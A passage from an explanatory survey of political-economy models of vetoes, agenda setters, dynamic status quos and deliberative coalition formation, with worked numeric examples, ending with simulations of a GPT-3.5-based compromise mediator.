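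Tsebelis's solution was to predict averages. If veto players are far apart, most possible status quos lie between them, so they should pass fewer important laws. He tested this on labour laws in 16 European countries and found that governments passed fewer significant laws when veto players were further apart ideologically. This held after controlling for how long each government lasted and how much it differed from its predecessor. The second control matters because a government that inherits policies it likes has little reason to change them, however few veto players there are, but it is only a rough substitute for knowing the status quo on each issue.

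The evidence on the American pivots is mixed. Tests based on congressional votes have found little support for the veto pivot, while other studies find that both pivots help explain postwar lawmaking. The filibuster pivot, however, explains little before the 1970s.

### Protecting good and bad policies alike

Miller describes a trade-off between an empty core, which leaves every policy open to replacement, and a large one, which prevents policy from changing when voters change their minds. Miller prefers a small core, ideally a single policy. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) takes no position on which institutions are better. People have reason to want more vetoes if they like the current policy and fewer if they dislike it.

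Some of the evidence Tsebelis cites suggests that vetoes preserve both good and bad conditions. Robert Franzese found that countries with many veto players tended to keep their existing pattern of deficits, high in Italy and low in Switzerland. Daniel Treisman studied 87 countries in the 1970s and 1980s and found that federal systems had locked in low inflation in rich countries and high inflation in developing ones. These findings count against a rival theory that many decision-makers lead to overspending. They also weaken the case for vetoes as a general safeguard, because a country may adopt them when its policies are already bad.

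Gordon and Landa, in *Polarized Preferences versus Polarizing Policies*, propose a way to measure the harm from gridlock. Suppose the five-member committee needs four votes to change the status quo of 8. If each member's dissatisfaction equals the squared distance between their position and the policy, the total is 91, and moving to 5 would reduce it to 46. The members at 1, 3 and 4 would gain 69 between them, while those at 8 and 9 would lose 9 and 15. The move would fail because only three members would vote for it.

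If the members could pay each other, the winners could give 18 to the member at 8 and 24 to the member at 9, which would split the net gain of 45 equally. Gordon and Landa use the total of these payments that are not made, 42 in this case, to measure how badly stuck the policy is. Unlike the acceptance rule, this measure requires comparing different people's gains and losses. A supporter of the four-vote rule could reply that the payments would not happen in practice, so a simple majority would impose the losses on the other two members.

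Vetoes may also shift decisions to the courts. If a court reinterprets a law and the new policy lies between the veto players' preferred positions, they can't agree to reverse it. Tsebelis uses this to explain why American courts could end school segregation and why the European Court of Justice drove European integration while member states needed unanimity to legislate. In 1987, the Single European Act let governments decide many questions by a qualified majority instead. They then passed hundreds of measures to create the single market, and the court became less active.

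## From 1996: When today's decision becomes tomorrow's status quo

Most laws stay in force until another law replaces them, so a vote on a law also settles the status quo for the next vote. The agents in the models of vetoes and pivotal voters ignore this and compare a proposal p only with the current status quo q. A far-sighted agent compares what will follow if p passes with what will follow if it fails.

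Suppose an agent at x loses the squared distance between x and the policy in force in each period. Let V(p) be the total loss the agent expects in later periods if they start with p as the status quo. The agent accepts p if

|x − p|² + V(p) < |x − q|² + V(q)

If no more votes will follow, this gives the same answer as the ordinary acceptance rule, since the winner stays in force. Otherwise, V depends on who will propose and vote later, and on what those people expect. When there is a known last vote, theorists work backwards from it. When there isn't, they usually look for strategies that depend only on the current status quo and that nobody would gain by abandoning.

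### A setter who gives ground

Suppose the median voter is at 0 and the status quo is 4. A setter at 10 makes a proposal in the first period, and a setter at −10 makes one in the second. Both periods count equally, and an indifferent voter votes yes.

If there were only one vote, the setter at 10 could not improve on the status quo of 4, because the median voter refuses everything above 4. But if 4 stays in place, the next setter, at −10, will propose −4, and it will pass because the median voter accepts anything between −4 and 4.

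| Policy in first period | Policy in second period | First setter's total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (no change) | −4 | 36 + 196 = 232 |
| 2 | −2 | 64 + 144 = 208 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 + 100 = 200 |
| −2 | −2 | 144 + 144 = 288 |

For any first policy y between 0 and 4, the second is −y and the total loss is (10 − y)² + (10 + y)², or 200 + 2y². The loss is smallest at y = 0, so the first setter offers the median voter's ideal point. Offering 4 would bring the first policy 4 units closer to the setter's ideal point, but the second policy would then move 8 units away, to −4.

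The example is a special case of the model in *Dynamics of Policymaking* (Buisseret and Bernhardt 2017), in which the setter may or may not lose power. With the numbers above, a setter who expects to be replaced with probability π should propose 10(1 − π), or keep the status quo if that is more than 4. The setter should therefore propose 2 if the probability of replacement is 80 percent, and concede nothing if it is 60 percent or less.

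The median voter doesn't need foresight here. Whoever proposes next, policy will end up as far from 0 as it is now, on either side, so choosing the policy closer to 0 today also keeps policy closer to 0 tomorrow.

### Voters who refuse their own ideal point

Foresight does change votes when the person with the decisive vote may lose it. Suppose the decisive voter is at 0 and the status quo is again 4, but after an election someone at 6 will hold the decisive vote and a setter at 10 will make the proposals. That setter will move policy to its reflection through 6, or to 10 if the reflection is beyond 10.

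| Policy now | Policy after the election | Total loss of the voter at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 + 100 = 100 |
| 4 (no change) | 8 | 16 + 64 = 80 |
| 5 | 7 | 25 + 49 = 74 |
| 6 | 6 | 36 + 36 = 72 |

The voter at 0 rejects a proposal of 0, their own ideal point, because it would make the next decisive voter so unhappy that the setter could get 10. They accept 5, even though it is farther away than the status quo. Their acceptance set is normally everything between −4 and 4, but here it is everything between 4 and about 6.3. Buisseret and Bernhardt show that far-sighted voters can depart from the ordinary rule in both ways.

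Setters, too, can do the opposite of what their ideal points suggest. Suppose the decisive voter is at 0 now and will be at −2 after the election, the next setter will be at −10, and the later period counts ten times as much because the policy will last longer. A current setter who is also at −10 could pass −4 now, but the voter at −2 would then refuse to go any farther left, and the setter's total loss would be 36 + 360 = 396. If the setter leaves the status quo of 4 in place, the voter at −2 will later accept −8, and the total loss is 196 + 40 = 236. So the left-wing setter proposes nothing. A right-wing setter at 10 would instead move policy left to −2, since nobody could then move it any farther left.

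Buisseret and Bernhardt see this pattern in the history of the House of Lords. In 1958 a Conservative government passed a law that let people without hereditary titles, including women, sit in the Lords. Labour opposed it, and its leader, Hugh Gaitskell, complained that it made the chamber look more respectable without changing its powers. In 1969, Labour members who wanted to abolish the Lords helped defeat their own government's plan to reform it. An American environmental group reasoned similarly when it opposed a climate bill in 2009. It asked how anyone would mobilise the public for further steps once the media had called the bill a landmark. These examples show that politicians and activists sometimes think this way, but the examples are hand-picked, and a party may have many other reasons to oppose a bill.

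### Random proposers

In the two-period example, everyone knows who will propose next. Baron (1996), in *A Dynamic Theory of Collective Goods Programs*, studied a legislature that decides on the same programme repeatedly, with no last period. In each period, every legislator is equally likely to be the proposer, and the last programme to pass is the status quo. Policy lies on a single dimension, such as the size of a benefit.

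Baron found that policy eventually converges to the median voter's ideal point. Until it does, legislators choose proposals partly to limit what their successors can do, as the setter at 10 did. Black's median result for committees therefore still holds when voters look ahead and only one randomly chosen member can propose at a time.

A similar result seemed plausible in more dimensions. Baron and Herron calculated the outcomes over a limited number of periods for three legislators with Euclidean preferences on a plane. Policies were more central when the legislators were more patient and had more periods ahead of them.

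Kalandrakis (2001), in *On The Centrality of Policy Outcomes in Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Games*, found the opposite for a different kind of policy. Three legislators divide a new dollar in every period, repeating the previous division if they reject a proposal. As in Baron's model, the proposer is chosen at random and there is no last period. In the equilibrium Kalandrakis constructs, each proposer eventually takes the whole dollar.

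Suppose member 1 got everything last time, and member 2 now proposes to take everything. Whether or not the proposal passes, member 3 gets nothing now and has a one-in-three chance of proposing next, so member 3 is indifferent and votes yes. The same will be true next time, so once one member has taken the whole dollar, every later proposer can take it too.

The expected wait to reach this point is at most two and a half periods, whatever the initial division and however patient the legislators are. A member with a small share may vote to give it up, because if someone else takes the whole dollar now, this member can take all of it when their own turn to propose comes. Under the old division, they would have had to buy someone's vote. The legislators don't mind these swings because they care only about their average share. *Majority Rule Dynamics with Endogenous Status Quo* extends the result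 to unequal chances of proposing, and finds that the proposer takes everything in all periods but the first two.

### Refusing a change that everyone wants today

In these models, each legislator's preferences stay the same over time. Dziuda and Loeper (2010), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, let preferences change with circumstances from one period to the next. Their basic model has two players, two alternatives and a fixed number of periods. Neither player has a special right to propose. Both vote in each period, and the status quo changes only if they agree to change it.

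Suppose a left-wing and a right-wing party must agree on high or low public spending. Three situations are equally likely in each period, and the numbers are each party's gain from high rather than low spending.

| Situation | Left-wing party | Right-wing party |
|---|---|---|
| Recession | +5 | +1 |
| Normal times | +4 | −4 |
| Debt scare | −1 | −5 |

Spending is low, there is a recession, and one more period will follow. Both parties would be better off today with high spending. But the right-wing party expects that, if times return to normal, the left-wing party will refuse to cut spending back. Agreeing to high spending therefore gives the right-wing party a one-in-three chance of losing 4, or 1.33 on average, which is more than the 1 it gains today, so it votes no. For the same reason, the left-wing party would block a cut during a debt scare if spending were already high.

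Dziuda and Loeper prove that players with almost identical preferences can vote as if their preferences were sharply opposed, and that very patient players may never agree to change anything. In larger groups, the problem gets worse as the required majority rises. This adds to the gridlock between pivotal voters, because a higher threshold requires more people to agree and also makes each of them more reluctant to do so.

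With an expiry date, spending automatically returns to its old level after one period, so the right-wing party can accept the increase without weakening its position later. Dziuda and Loeper find that, under fairly mild conditions, players do better on the whole when the status quo is fixed in this way. Ali and colleagues quote US Senator Dianne Feinstein, who called the expiry dates in the tax cuts of the early 2000s "critical to my decision to support this legislation". However, a model with only two alternatives leaves out other ways to reassure an opponent, such as a smaller increase in spending.

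### A setter who must announce the agenda

McKelvey's setter can lead voters through a series of proposals to any policy the setter likes, but only because the voters never look ahead. In 1984, Shepsle and Weingast studied voters who do. Their setter announces the whole list of proposals in advance, and the winner of each vote faces the next proposal. They found that the setter can get only policies that the initial status quo doesn't cover, which means policies that majorities could reach from it in one or two steps.

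Ali and colleagues use an example with four policies to show why the announcement matters. The status quo is z, and the setter and three voters rank the policies as follows.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

A majority prefers y to z, x to y, and w to x. Sincere voters would therefore pass y, then x, then w, the setter's favourite. But all three voters prefer z, the original status quo, to w.

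If the setter announces the same list to far-sighted voters, the plan fails. They know that if x replaces y in the second vote, w will win the third. A majority prefers y to w, so it rejects x and then w, and the setter ends up with y.

The best announcement is x first and y second. If voters reject x, y will beat z, so the first vote is effectively between x and y, and a majority prefers x. But no announced list can get far-sighted voters to accept w.

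### A setter who decides as they go

Now suppose the setter announces nothing and chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote. Ali and colleagues call this "real-time" agenda control. The setter is more flexible, but can no longer make binding promises or threats about later proposals. Everyone knows how many votes there will be.

In the last vote, the setter proposes the policy they like best among those that can beat the status quo. They propose y if the status quo is z, x if it is y, and w if it is x. Working backwards gives the outcome for any number of votes.

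| Current status quo | Outcome with one vote left | Two votes left | Three votes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | x | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| w | w | w | w |

With three votes, the setter starts by proposing y. If y passes, it becomes the status quo for the remaining two votes, and the outcome will be w. If y fails, z remains the status quo, and the outcome will be x. The voters are therefore choosing between w and x, and voters 1 and 3 prefer w, so y passes. The same two voters then pass x and w for the same reason.

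Voter 1 begins by voting to replace z, their favourite policy, with y, the one they like least. This violates the ordinary acceptance rule, and makes sense only because voter 1 expects z to lose eventually anyway and prefers w to x. The voters would all be better off if they could agree to keep z, but the agreement would collapse at the last vote, when voters 2 and 3 would both prefer y.

Ali and colleagues call a problem *manipulable* if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer. They prove that the setter gets their favourite from every starting point if and only if the problem is manipulable, provided that there are finitely many policies, nobody is indifferent between any two, and the number of votes is at least one less than the number of policies. The result also holds if the process ends when the first proposal passes.

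To see why manipulability matters, suppose that x beats both w and z, while w beats y, and the other majority preferences stay the same. Once x is the status quo, no proposal can please both the setter and a majority, so a setter starting from z will get x and never w. A setter who could commit to an announced list would do better by proposing w first and y second. Voters would accept w because they would otherwise get y. Without that commitment, the threat of y isn't credible, because the setter would propose x instead at the second vote.

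### Why three dimensions are enough

Many spatial problems are manipulable. Ali and colleagues prove this for an odd number of voters with Euclidean preferences in three or more dimensions, as long as the ideal points are not arranged in certain special ways. In three dimensions, no four ideal points, counting the setter's, can lie on the same plane, a condition that randomly scattered points almost always satisfy.

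Let a be the setter's ideal point and x any other policy in three dimensions. The proof finds a small change to x that both the setter and a majority prefer:

1. Draw the plane through x at right angles to the line from x to a. A small sideways move within this plane hardly affects the setter. If a is 10 units away, a move of 0.1 adds only about 0.0005 to the distance.
2. Project each voter's ideal point straight onto the plane. For moves within the plane, each voter wants policy to get closer to their own projected point.
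3. Draw a line in the plane through x and some voter's projected point, choosing one that isn't x itself. At most two voters have projected points on this line. If three did, their ideal points and the setter's would all lie on one plane.
4. With n voters, at least (n − 1)/2 of the other projected points are on one side of the line. Move policy slightly towards that side, at an angle that also brings it a little closer to the point chosen in step 3. All the voters on that side gain, and so does the voter from step 3, which makes a majority.
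5. Now add a much smaller step straight towards a. The majority is still better off if the step is small enough. The setter is also better off, because in the example a step of 0.001 more than makes up for the 0.0005 lost by moving sideways.

The last step works because the voters' gain from a sideways move is roughly proportional to its length, while the setter's loss is proportional to the length squared. The setter therefore loses almost nothing from small enough moves.

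When policies vary continuously, the setter might get very close to a without reaching it. However small the margin, some number of votes brings the setter within it, provided that voters who are indifferent between two outcomes always break the tie the same way. This holds even when the voters' ideal points are close together and the setter's is far from all of them. In that case, a setter who had to announce the agenda could get only a policy near the initial status quo.

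The theorem doesn't guarantee that the number of votes will be small. That number depends on how much the setter can be sure of gaining each time, which may be very little when the ideal points almost lie on one plane. The theorem also requires voters to foresee the whole sequence correctly. Ali and colleagues leave open what happens when some voters look only a few steps ahead, or when voters form a bloc so that the setter can't play them off against each other.

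### One and two dimensions

In one dimension, a setter who can hold extra votes does no better than with the single offer that Romer and Rosenthal studied, because once that offer has passed, no further change suits both the setter and the median voter.

In two dimensions, step 4 of the proof can fail. The plane in step 1 becomes a line, so there are only two sideways directions to try, and possibly neither has majority support. Ali and colleagues report that manipulability always fails in two dimensions if the setter's ideal point is outside the smallest convex shape containing the voters' ideal points.

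In the three-voter town, the voters' ideal points are A (0,0), B (6,0) and C (0,6), the status quo is (2,2), and the setter is at (10,10). The setter can get (4,4) in a single vote with the support of B and C. Another vote gains the setter nothing, because A refuses any move towards the setter, and the only proposals that both B and C would accept from (4,4) take policy back towards A.

If we add a third issue, on which all three voters want 0, the setter wants 1 and the status quo is 1, the setter can propose moving from (4,4,1) to (4.1,4.1,0.5). B and C accept because their distance from policy falls from 4.58 to 4.55. The setter's distance falls from 8.49 to 8.36. The four ideal points no longer lie on one plane, so the theorem applies, and with enough rounds of voting the setter can get arbitrarily close to their ideal on all three issues. A setter therefore has a reason to reopen a settled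 question just to use it in bargaining.

The setter has even more power if proposals can combine a policy with payments between the people involved. Any problem then becomes manipulable, and three rounds of voting are enough under majority rule. With five voters, for example, each proposal needs the support of only three, so the setter can take everything from two voters at a time. Requiring a larger majority slows this down but doesn't prevent it unless someone has a veto. If four of the five must agree, the setter needs at most five rounds.

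### What happens without a deadline

The setter's power in these results depends on everyone knowing which vote is the last. Diermeier and Fong (2010), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, also assume one permanent setter, but after each vote the setter can, with high probability, make another proposal. They find that being able to propose again weakens the setter.

In one of their examples, the setter and two other members divide 10 dollars, and the current division is (3,3,4), with the setter's share first. With a single vote, the setter would propose (7,3,0), and member 2 wouldn't object because their share would stay the same. But if the setter can propose again, (7,3,0) would lead to (10,0,0), because member 3 would have nothing left to lose. Member 2 foresees this and refuses, defending member 3's share to protect their own. The best division the setter can get is (4,3,3).

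The same thing can happen with positions in space. Diermeier and Fong describe seven policies by how the members rank them, and the following positions fit those rankings. The three members, one of whom is the setter, have ideal points at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 20 units. The seven policies are the three ideal points, the triangle's centre, and a compromise for each pair of members, just outside the triangle. Each compromise is 10.4 units from the ideal points of that pair and 20.3 from the third member's. The centre is 11.5 units from each ideal point.

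Suppose the status quo is the compromise between the other two members, which is the worst policy for the setter. If there were only one vote, the setter could replace it with their own compromise with member 2, which is as far from member 2 as the status quo is. With another vote to follow, the setter could then pass their own ideal point with the support of member 3, who is 20 units from it and 20.3 from the compromise. That would leave member 2 20 units from the policy too, so member 2 refuses the first change, and member 3 would refuse the equivalent offer for the same reason. The status quo therefore remains in place even though the setter controls every proposal.

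Ali and colleagues apply this logic to their four policies. Without a deadline, x is bound to lead to w. A majority prefers y to w, so once y is in force, voters won't replace it with x or w. Starting from z, the setter gets only y, although three votes with a deadline would have been enough to reach w. Starting from y, the setter can't change the policy, although even a single vote would have been enough to reach x.

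They prove that, when there are finitely many policies and no one is indifferent between any two of them, adding votes to a finite series never hurts the setter, but an endless series is never better for the setter than a single vote. A setter may therefore benefit from creating a deadline, for instance by attaching a proposal to a bill that must pass by a certain date.

Which model fits depends on the decision. A budget for a particular year has a natural deadline because it must be settled before the year ends. A pension programme that continues until someone changes it is closer to Diermeier and Fong's model. Ali and colleagues mention evidence that the chairs of US congressional committees have unusual influence over policy. This suggests that controlling proposals is valuable, but it can't distinguish between the two models. Diermeier and Fong point to a study that found this control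 less valuable than a standard bargaining model predicts. The mutual protection in their model could explain that finding, although other things could too.

### Letting members choose whether to propose

If a permanent setter is so powerful, a group might change how it picks its proposer. Gersbach (2025), in *Propose or Vote*, reports earlier work with Valkanova in which drawing a new setter at random each round gives setters a reason to propose the policy that beats all others, if there is one. Gersbach's own procedure aims to find that policy in a single round. Each member chooses either to propose or to vote. If only one member proposes, that proposal takes effect without a vote. If more do, the remaining members vote on two of the proposals, drawn at random.

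With an odd number of members on a single dimension, there is an equilibrium in which only the median voter makes a proposal, and it is their own ideal point. If a member to the left of the median also makes a proposal, that member gives up their vote, so the remaining voters to the right of the median outnumber those to the left by one. The voters on the right all prefer the median's proposal, so it wins.

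With an even number of members, the procedure can produce extreme results. Suppose four members are at −4, −3, 3 and 4, and the two at the ends propose their own ideal points. The members at −3 and 3 split their votes, and a coin toss decides between −4 and 4. None of the four can do better by acting differently on their own. Gersbach suggests adding an artificial voter to make the number odd, and proves that a version of the procedure with repeated elimination votes then has only one equilibrium, in which the median voter proposes. These results are for a single dimension, where the median voter already limits a permanent setter.

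## From 2020: Coalitions that form around compromise proposals

In most models of agenda control, only certain people can make proposals. In 2020, Elkind and colleagues released a model in which anyone can, and agents form coalitions around the proposals they accept. The researchers had in mind online platforms such as LiquidFeedback and Polis, where people suggest ideas and respond to each other's.

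Each agent follows the ordinary acceptance rule, and the status quo stays the same throughout, which prevents chains like McKelvey's.

Among the proposals they accept, agents care only about the size of the coalition. A deliberation *succeeds* if it ends with a coalition around a most popular proposal, one that no other proposal beats in the number of agents willing to accept it, and the coalition includes all the agents who accept that proposal. If they are a majority, they can vote it through.

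### Four ways to build a coalition

Elkind and colleagues study four kinds of move:

- **Deviate:** one agent leaves for a coalition at least as large as its own.
- **Follow:** a whole coalition joins another and adopts its proposal.
- **Merge:** two coalitions unite behind a new proposal that all their members accept.
- **Compromise:** the members of two coalitions who accept a new proposal form a coalition around it, and the others stay behind. The new coalition must be larger than either of the old ones.

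Agents never join a coalition whose proposal they don't accept. The table shows whether each move always leads to a most popular proposal.

| Move | One dimension | Two or more dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Deviate | no | no |
| Follow | yes | no |
| Merge | yes | no |
| Compromise | yes | yes, if every point is available as a proposal |

Even on a line, agents who deviate one at a time can fail to reach the most popular proposal. Suppose the status quo is 0, three agents are at −1, three are at 1 and four are at 5, and each group supports its own ideal point. The most popular proposal is 1, which the agents at 1 and 5 all accept. But nobody at 5 will leave a coalition of four for a coalition of three, and the agents at 1 won't move to 5 because the status quo is closer to them. If the four agents at 5 can move together, they join the three at 1 and form a coalition of seven.

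On a line, following is always enough to reach a proposal with the most possible support. Suppose two coalitions support different proposals to the right of the status quo, which is at 0. Anyone who accepts the farther proposal has an ideal point more than halfway from 0 to it, and therefore more than halfway to the nearer one, so they accept the nearer one too. This means the coalition with the farther proposal can always join the other. Coalitions can keep merging this way until each side of the status quo has only one, and the larger of the two then has as much support as any proposal can get.

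The coalition that moves in this argument adopts a smaller change, and the same tendency toward smaller changes exists in any number of dimensions. An agent at x accepts the proposal p over the status quo q if 2(p − q)·(x − q) > |p − q|². If the proposal goes only a fraction t of the way from q to p, the left side is multiplied by t and the right side by t², so the smaller change keeps every supporter of p and may gain more. Agents who care only about the size of their coalition may therefore settle for very little change.

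### A compromise on the plane

Elkind and colleagues give an example with the status quo at (0,0). Two agents, at (−3,3) and (−3,4), support (−3,3). Two others, at (3,3) and (3,4), support (3,3). Neither side accepts the other's proposal, so no agent can deviate to the other coalition and neither coalition can follow the other. All four agents accept (0,3), so the coalitions can merge around that proposal.

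We now add an agent at (−4,0) to the left coalition and one at (4,0) to the right. The table gives the distances for the left coalition, and by symmetry those for the right are the same.

| Agent | To the status quo | To (−3,3) | To (3,3) | To (0,3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−3,3) | 4.24 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| (−3,4) | 5 | 1 | 6.08 | 3.16 |
| (−4,0) | 4 | 3.16 | 7.62 | 5 |

The agents at (−4,0) and (4,0) both refuse (0,3), so the coalitions can't merge there. They can't merge anywhere else either, because the status quo is directly between these two agents and no proposal is better for both. Instead, the original four agents compromise by forming a coalition at (0,3) without the other two. This coalition is larger than either of the old coalitions of three.

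In the original example, the only available proposals are (−3,3), (3,3) and (0,3), so four supporters is the maximum. If agents can propose any point on the plane, five of the six accept (0.05, 0.5). The fifth supporter, the agent at (4,0), is only 0.02 units closer to this proposal than to the status quo. The agent at (−3,3) is 3.94 units from the proposal instead of 3, and barely better off than under the status quo.

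A winning policy can also lose a later vote. If the group adopts (0,3) and then allows new proposals, (−0.2, 2.6) defeats it by four votes to two. The agents at (−3,3) and (−3,4) join the two who were outside the coalition.

### Why compromises work when every point is available

Elkind and colleagues prove that compromises between two coalitions at a time always succeed in a Euclidean space of any dimension, provided that agents can propose any point. On a plane, the argument shows that some compromise is possible until the deliberation succeeds:

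1. Suppose only two coalitions remain, and neither has as many members as a most popular proposal has potential supporters. All those supporters are in the two coalitions, and they outnumber each one. They can therefore form a new coalition around that proposal.
2. If there are three or more coalitions, take the largest and call its proposal a. Draw a line through the status quo at right angles to the direction of a. Every member of this coalition is on a's side, at least half the distance from the status quo to a away from the line. They all stay on that side if the line turns very slightly around the status quo.
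3. If an agent from another coalition is on the same side of a slightly turned line, a small enough step from the status quo across that line suits this agent and the whole of the largest coalition. They can form a larger coalition.
4. Otherwise, all the agents outside the largest coalition are in a wedge on the opposite side of the status quo, narrower than half the plane. A small step into the middle of the wedge suits them all, so any two of their coalitions can merge.

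In the example, once four agents have gathered at (0,3), the line in step 2 is the horizontal axis, which passes through the agent at (4,0). Turning the line slightly clockwise puts this agent on the same side as the four, and (0.05, 0.5) is a small step across the turned line.

### Yes-or-no issues

The proof works only if agents can propose very small changes, which is impossible if every issue is a yes-or-no choice. Suppose a town has no library, pool or park, and five agents disagree about which to build. The distance between two packages is the number of issues on which they differ.

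| Agent | Wants | Currently supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | library | library |
| 2 | pool | pool |
| 3 | library and pool | pool |
| 4 | park | park |
| 5 | library and park | park |

Agents 1, 3 and 5 would all accept building only the library, the most popular proposal. But if agent 3 joins agent 1, their coalition has only two members, no more than agent 3's current coalition. The same is true of agent 5. Moving is attractive only if agents 3 and 5 do it together, which requires a compromise among three coalitions.

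Elkind and colleagues show that with d ≥ 3 issues, a successful deliberation may require at least d coalitions to compromise at once. With four issues, the exact number is five. Later work found that this number can grow exponentially with the number of issues.

Merging is enough if the proposals form a tree, with the status quo at the root and each draft building on an earlier one. Everyone whose ideal draft is on a branch accepts the first draft on that branch, so they can all unite behind it.

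### How long deliberation can take

Deviations end fairly quickly. If an agent moves from a coalition of three to one of four, the sum of the squared coalition sizes rises from 25 to 29. Every deviation raises this sum by at least 2, and with n agents the sum can't exceed n². Ten agents can therefore make at most 45 deviations, even if they all start alone.

Compromises can take much longer because members who don't support the new proposal stay behind in their old coalitions. Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2022), in *Complexity of Deliberative Coalition Formation*, prove that a sequence of two-coalition compromises among n agents always ends within 2ⁿ moves. They give a coalition of size s a score of 2ˢ − 1. A new coalition has at least one more member than the larger of the two old ones, so its score exceeds their combined score. The total therefore rises with every compromise, but it can't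 exceed 2ⁿ − 1.

They also found cases where the number of moves is exponential. For example, two coalitions of nine might produce one of ten and two fragments of four, so the largest coalition grows by only one and the fragments must start building again. Repeating this pattern can take roughly 2 to the power of √n/2 moves for n agents. With 10,000 agents, that is about 750 trillion moves, whereas a well-chosen order of moves needs at most about 100 million.

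The slow case requires groups that can exclude people precisely. Suppose each agent wants one unit spent on their own project and nothing on anyone else's, and the status quo is no spending. Any group can then propose dividing one unit equally among its members' projects, which all of its members and no one else will accept. But this example needs a separate dimension for each agent, and Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg leave open whether deliberation can be this slow when the number of dimensions is fixed.

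Someone who knew every agent's ideal point could find a most popular proposal without deliberation. On a plane, they could rotate a line around the status quo, find the position with the most agents on one side, and propose a small step toward that side. When the number of dimensions can grow, finding a most popular proposal is NP-complete, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP. Checking whether there is a proposal everyone would accept is still easy in Euclidean space, but is NP-complete for yes-or-no issues.

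### A mediator to suggest compromises

The original model doesn't explain how agents find a compromise. In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025) add a *mediator*, a program that repeatedly chooses two coalitions and suggests a proposal to them. They aim to help large groups write a shared document, such as a community's constitution.

Each agent starts as a coalition of one. The mediator picks one coalition at random and pairs it with its nearest neighbour. A setting can make the mediator favour coalitions near the centre of the group or far from it. At the strongest outward setting, the mediator is about 2.7 times as likely to pick the farthest coalition as one exactly at the centre.

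The mediator then suggests an average of the two coalitions' proposals, weighted by size. If coalition A supports a and coalition B supports b, the compromise is

p = (|A|a + |B|b) / (|A| + |B|)

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of members. Those who accept form a new coalition around p. Under an optional rule called coalition discipline, nobody can leave a coalition unless enough of its members accept. The process stops when one coalition is large enough, usually a majority.

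Agents in this version may move to a smaller coalition, so the earlier guarantee of success doesn't apply. Briman and colleagues rely on simulations instead.

### Nine agents against one

Suppose nine agents are at 0, one is at 10, and the status quo is 20. The weighted compromise is (9 × 0 + 1 × 10)/10 = 1. The lone agent accepts it because it is 9 units away and the status quo is 10. The nine move one unit from their ideal point. (If a majority were enough, the nine would already have stopped, so this offer makes sense only if the group needs everyone's agreement or the ten belong to a larger group.)

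The lone agent is weak because of both the weighting and the bad status quo. If the status quo were 15, the lone agent would be only 5 units from it and would reject a proposal at 1. All ten agents would accept a proposal at 6, but the mediator wouldn't suggest it because its formula ignores the status quo.

The paper's general formula doesn't produce this average. It gives the point with the smallest weighted sum of distances to the two proposals, which in this example is 0, the larger coalition's own proposal. The lone agent would refuse it, since 0 and 20 are equally far from 10. Minimising the weighted sum of *squared* distances gives the average of 1.

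The average has its own weakness, because an agent can gain by exaggerating. If the lone agent claims an ideal point of 100, the mediator suggests 10, which is the agent's true ideal point. The nine accept because 20 is worse for them. Briman and colleagues assume that the mediator knows everyone's real ideal point and leave strategic misreporting for later work.

Whether 1 is a fair compromise depends on what the minority is entitled to. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard called the proportional veto core. A group with 10 percent of the agents can block a policy if all its members prefer more than 90 percent of the alternatives to it. For a group with 90 percent of the agents, the threshold drops to more than 10 percent of the alternatives.

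If the alternatives are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the lone agent blocks everything below 1 and the other nine block everything above 1. Only 1 survives, which is also the weighted average. If the alternatives are instead the agents' own ideal points, in proportion to their numbers, the lone agent prefers only 10 percent of them to 0 and can't block it, so 0 survives and the minority gets nothing. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of alternatives has to be broadly acceptable to the agents.

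### The acceptance formulas

Briman and colleagues posted two versions of the paper, and one has a misprint in the acceptance rule. There, the rule compares an agent's distance to the proposal with that same distance, so no agent could accept any proposal. The other version correctly compares the agent's distance to the proposal with its distance to the status quo.

They also consider agents who sometimes accept a proposal that is worse for them than the status quo. An agent at x certainly accepts p if d(x, p) ≤ d(x, q), and otherwise accepts with probability

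(2 / (σ√(2π))) · exp(−d(x, p)² / (2σ²))

where a larger σ is supposed to make the agent more altruistic. The table applies this formula to an agent 10 units from the status quo.

| Distance to proposal | σ = 10 | σ = 20 | σ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10.1 | 4.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

Acceptance drops from certain to very unlikely as soon as the proposal is slightly worse than the status quo. Just past this point, the agent meant to be most altruistic is the least likely to accept. This happens because the formula gives the height of a bell curve, which falls as the curve widens, rather than a probability that starts at 1. It can give values above 1 when σ is below about 0.8, although the simulations didn't use σ this small. Replacing the formula with exp(−(d(x, p) − d(x, q))² / (2σ²)) would remove the jump and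 make acceptance always increase with σ.

### Simulations with points and sentences

Briman and colleagues first tested the mediator on a square with sides of 200 units. They placed the status quo at random and scattered between 10 and 1,000 ideal points, either evenly or in up to four clusters. They ran each combination of settings 100 times and counted a run as a failure if it lasted more than 10,000 rounds.

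Agents always reached agreement, except in some runs that combined the strict acceptance rule with coalition discipline. These failures resemble the planar example, where one dissenter on each side prevents a merger. Even a small chance of accepting a worse proposal may eventually break such a deadlock. With discipline, however, the final proposal was closer on average to the ideal points of its supporters. The number of rounds rose in proportion to the number of agents.

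They then replaced points with sentences of up to 15 words about dealing with global warming. GPT-3.5, a language model from 2023, wrote the agents' ideal sentences and the compromises. An encoder program turned each sentence into a list of 512 numbers, called an *embedding*, so the mediator could measure distances between sentences. Most versions of the mediator had GPT-3.5 write ten sentences that combined two coalitions' positions, then chose the one closest to the weighted average of those positions.

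| What the mediator requested | Mean rounds to agreement |
|---|---|
| ten combined sentences, first prompt | 4.8 |
| ten combined sentences, second prompt | 5.1 |
| ten combined sentences, third prompt | 5.5 |
| one combined sentence | 7.5 |
| one random sentence | 41.8 |

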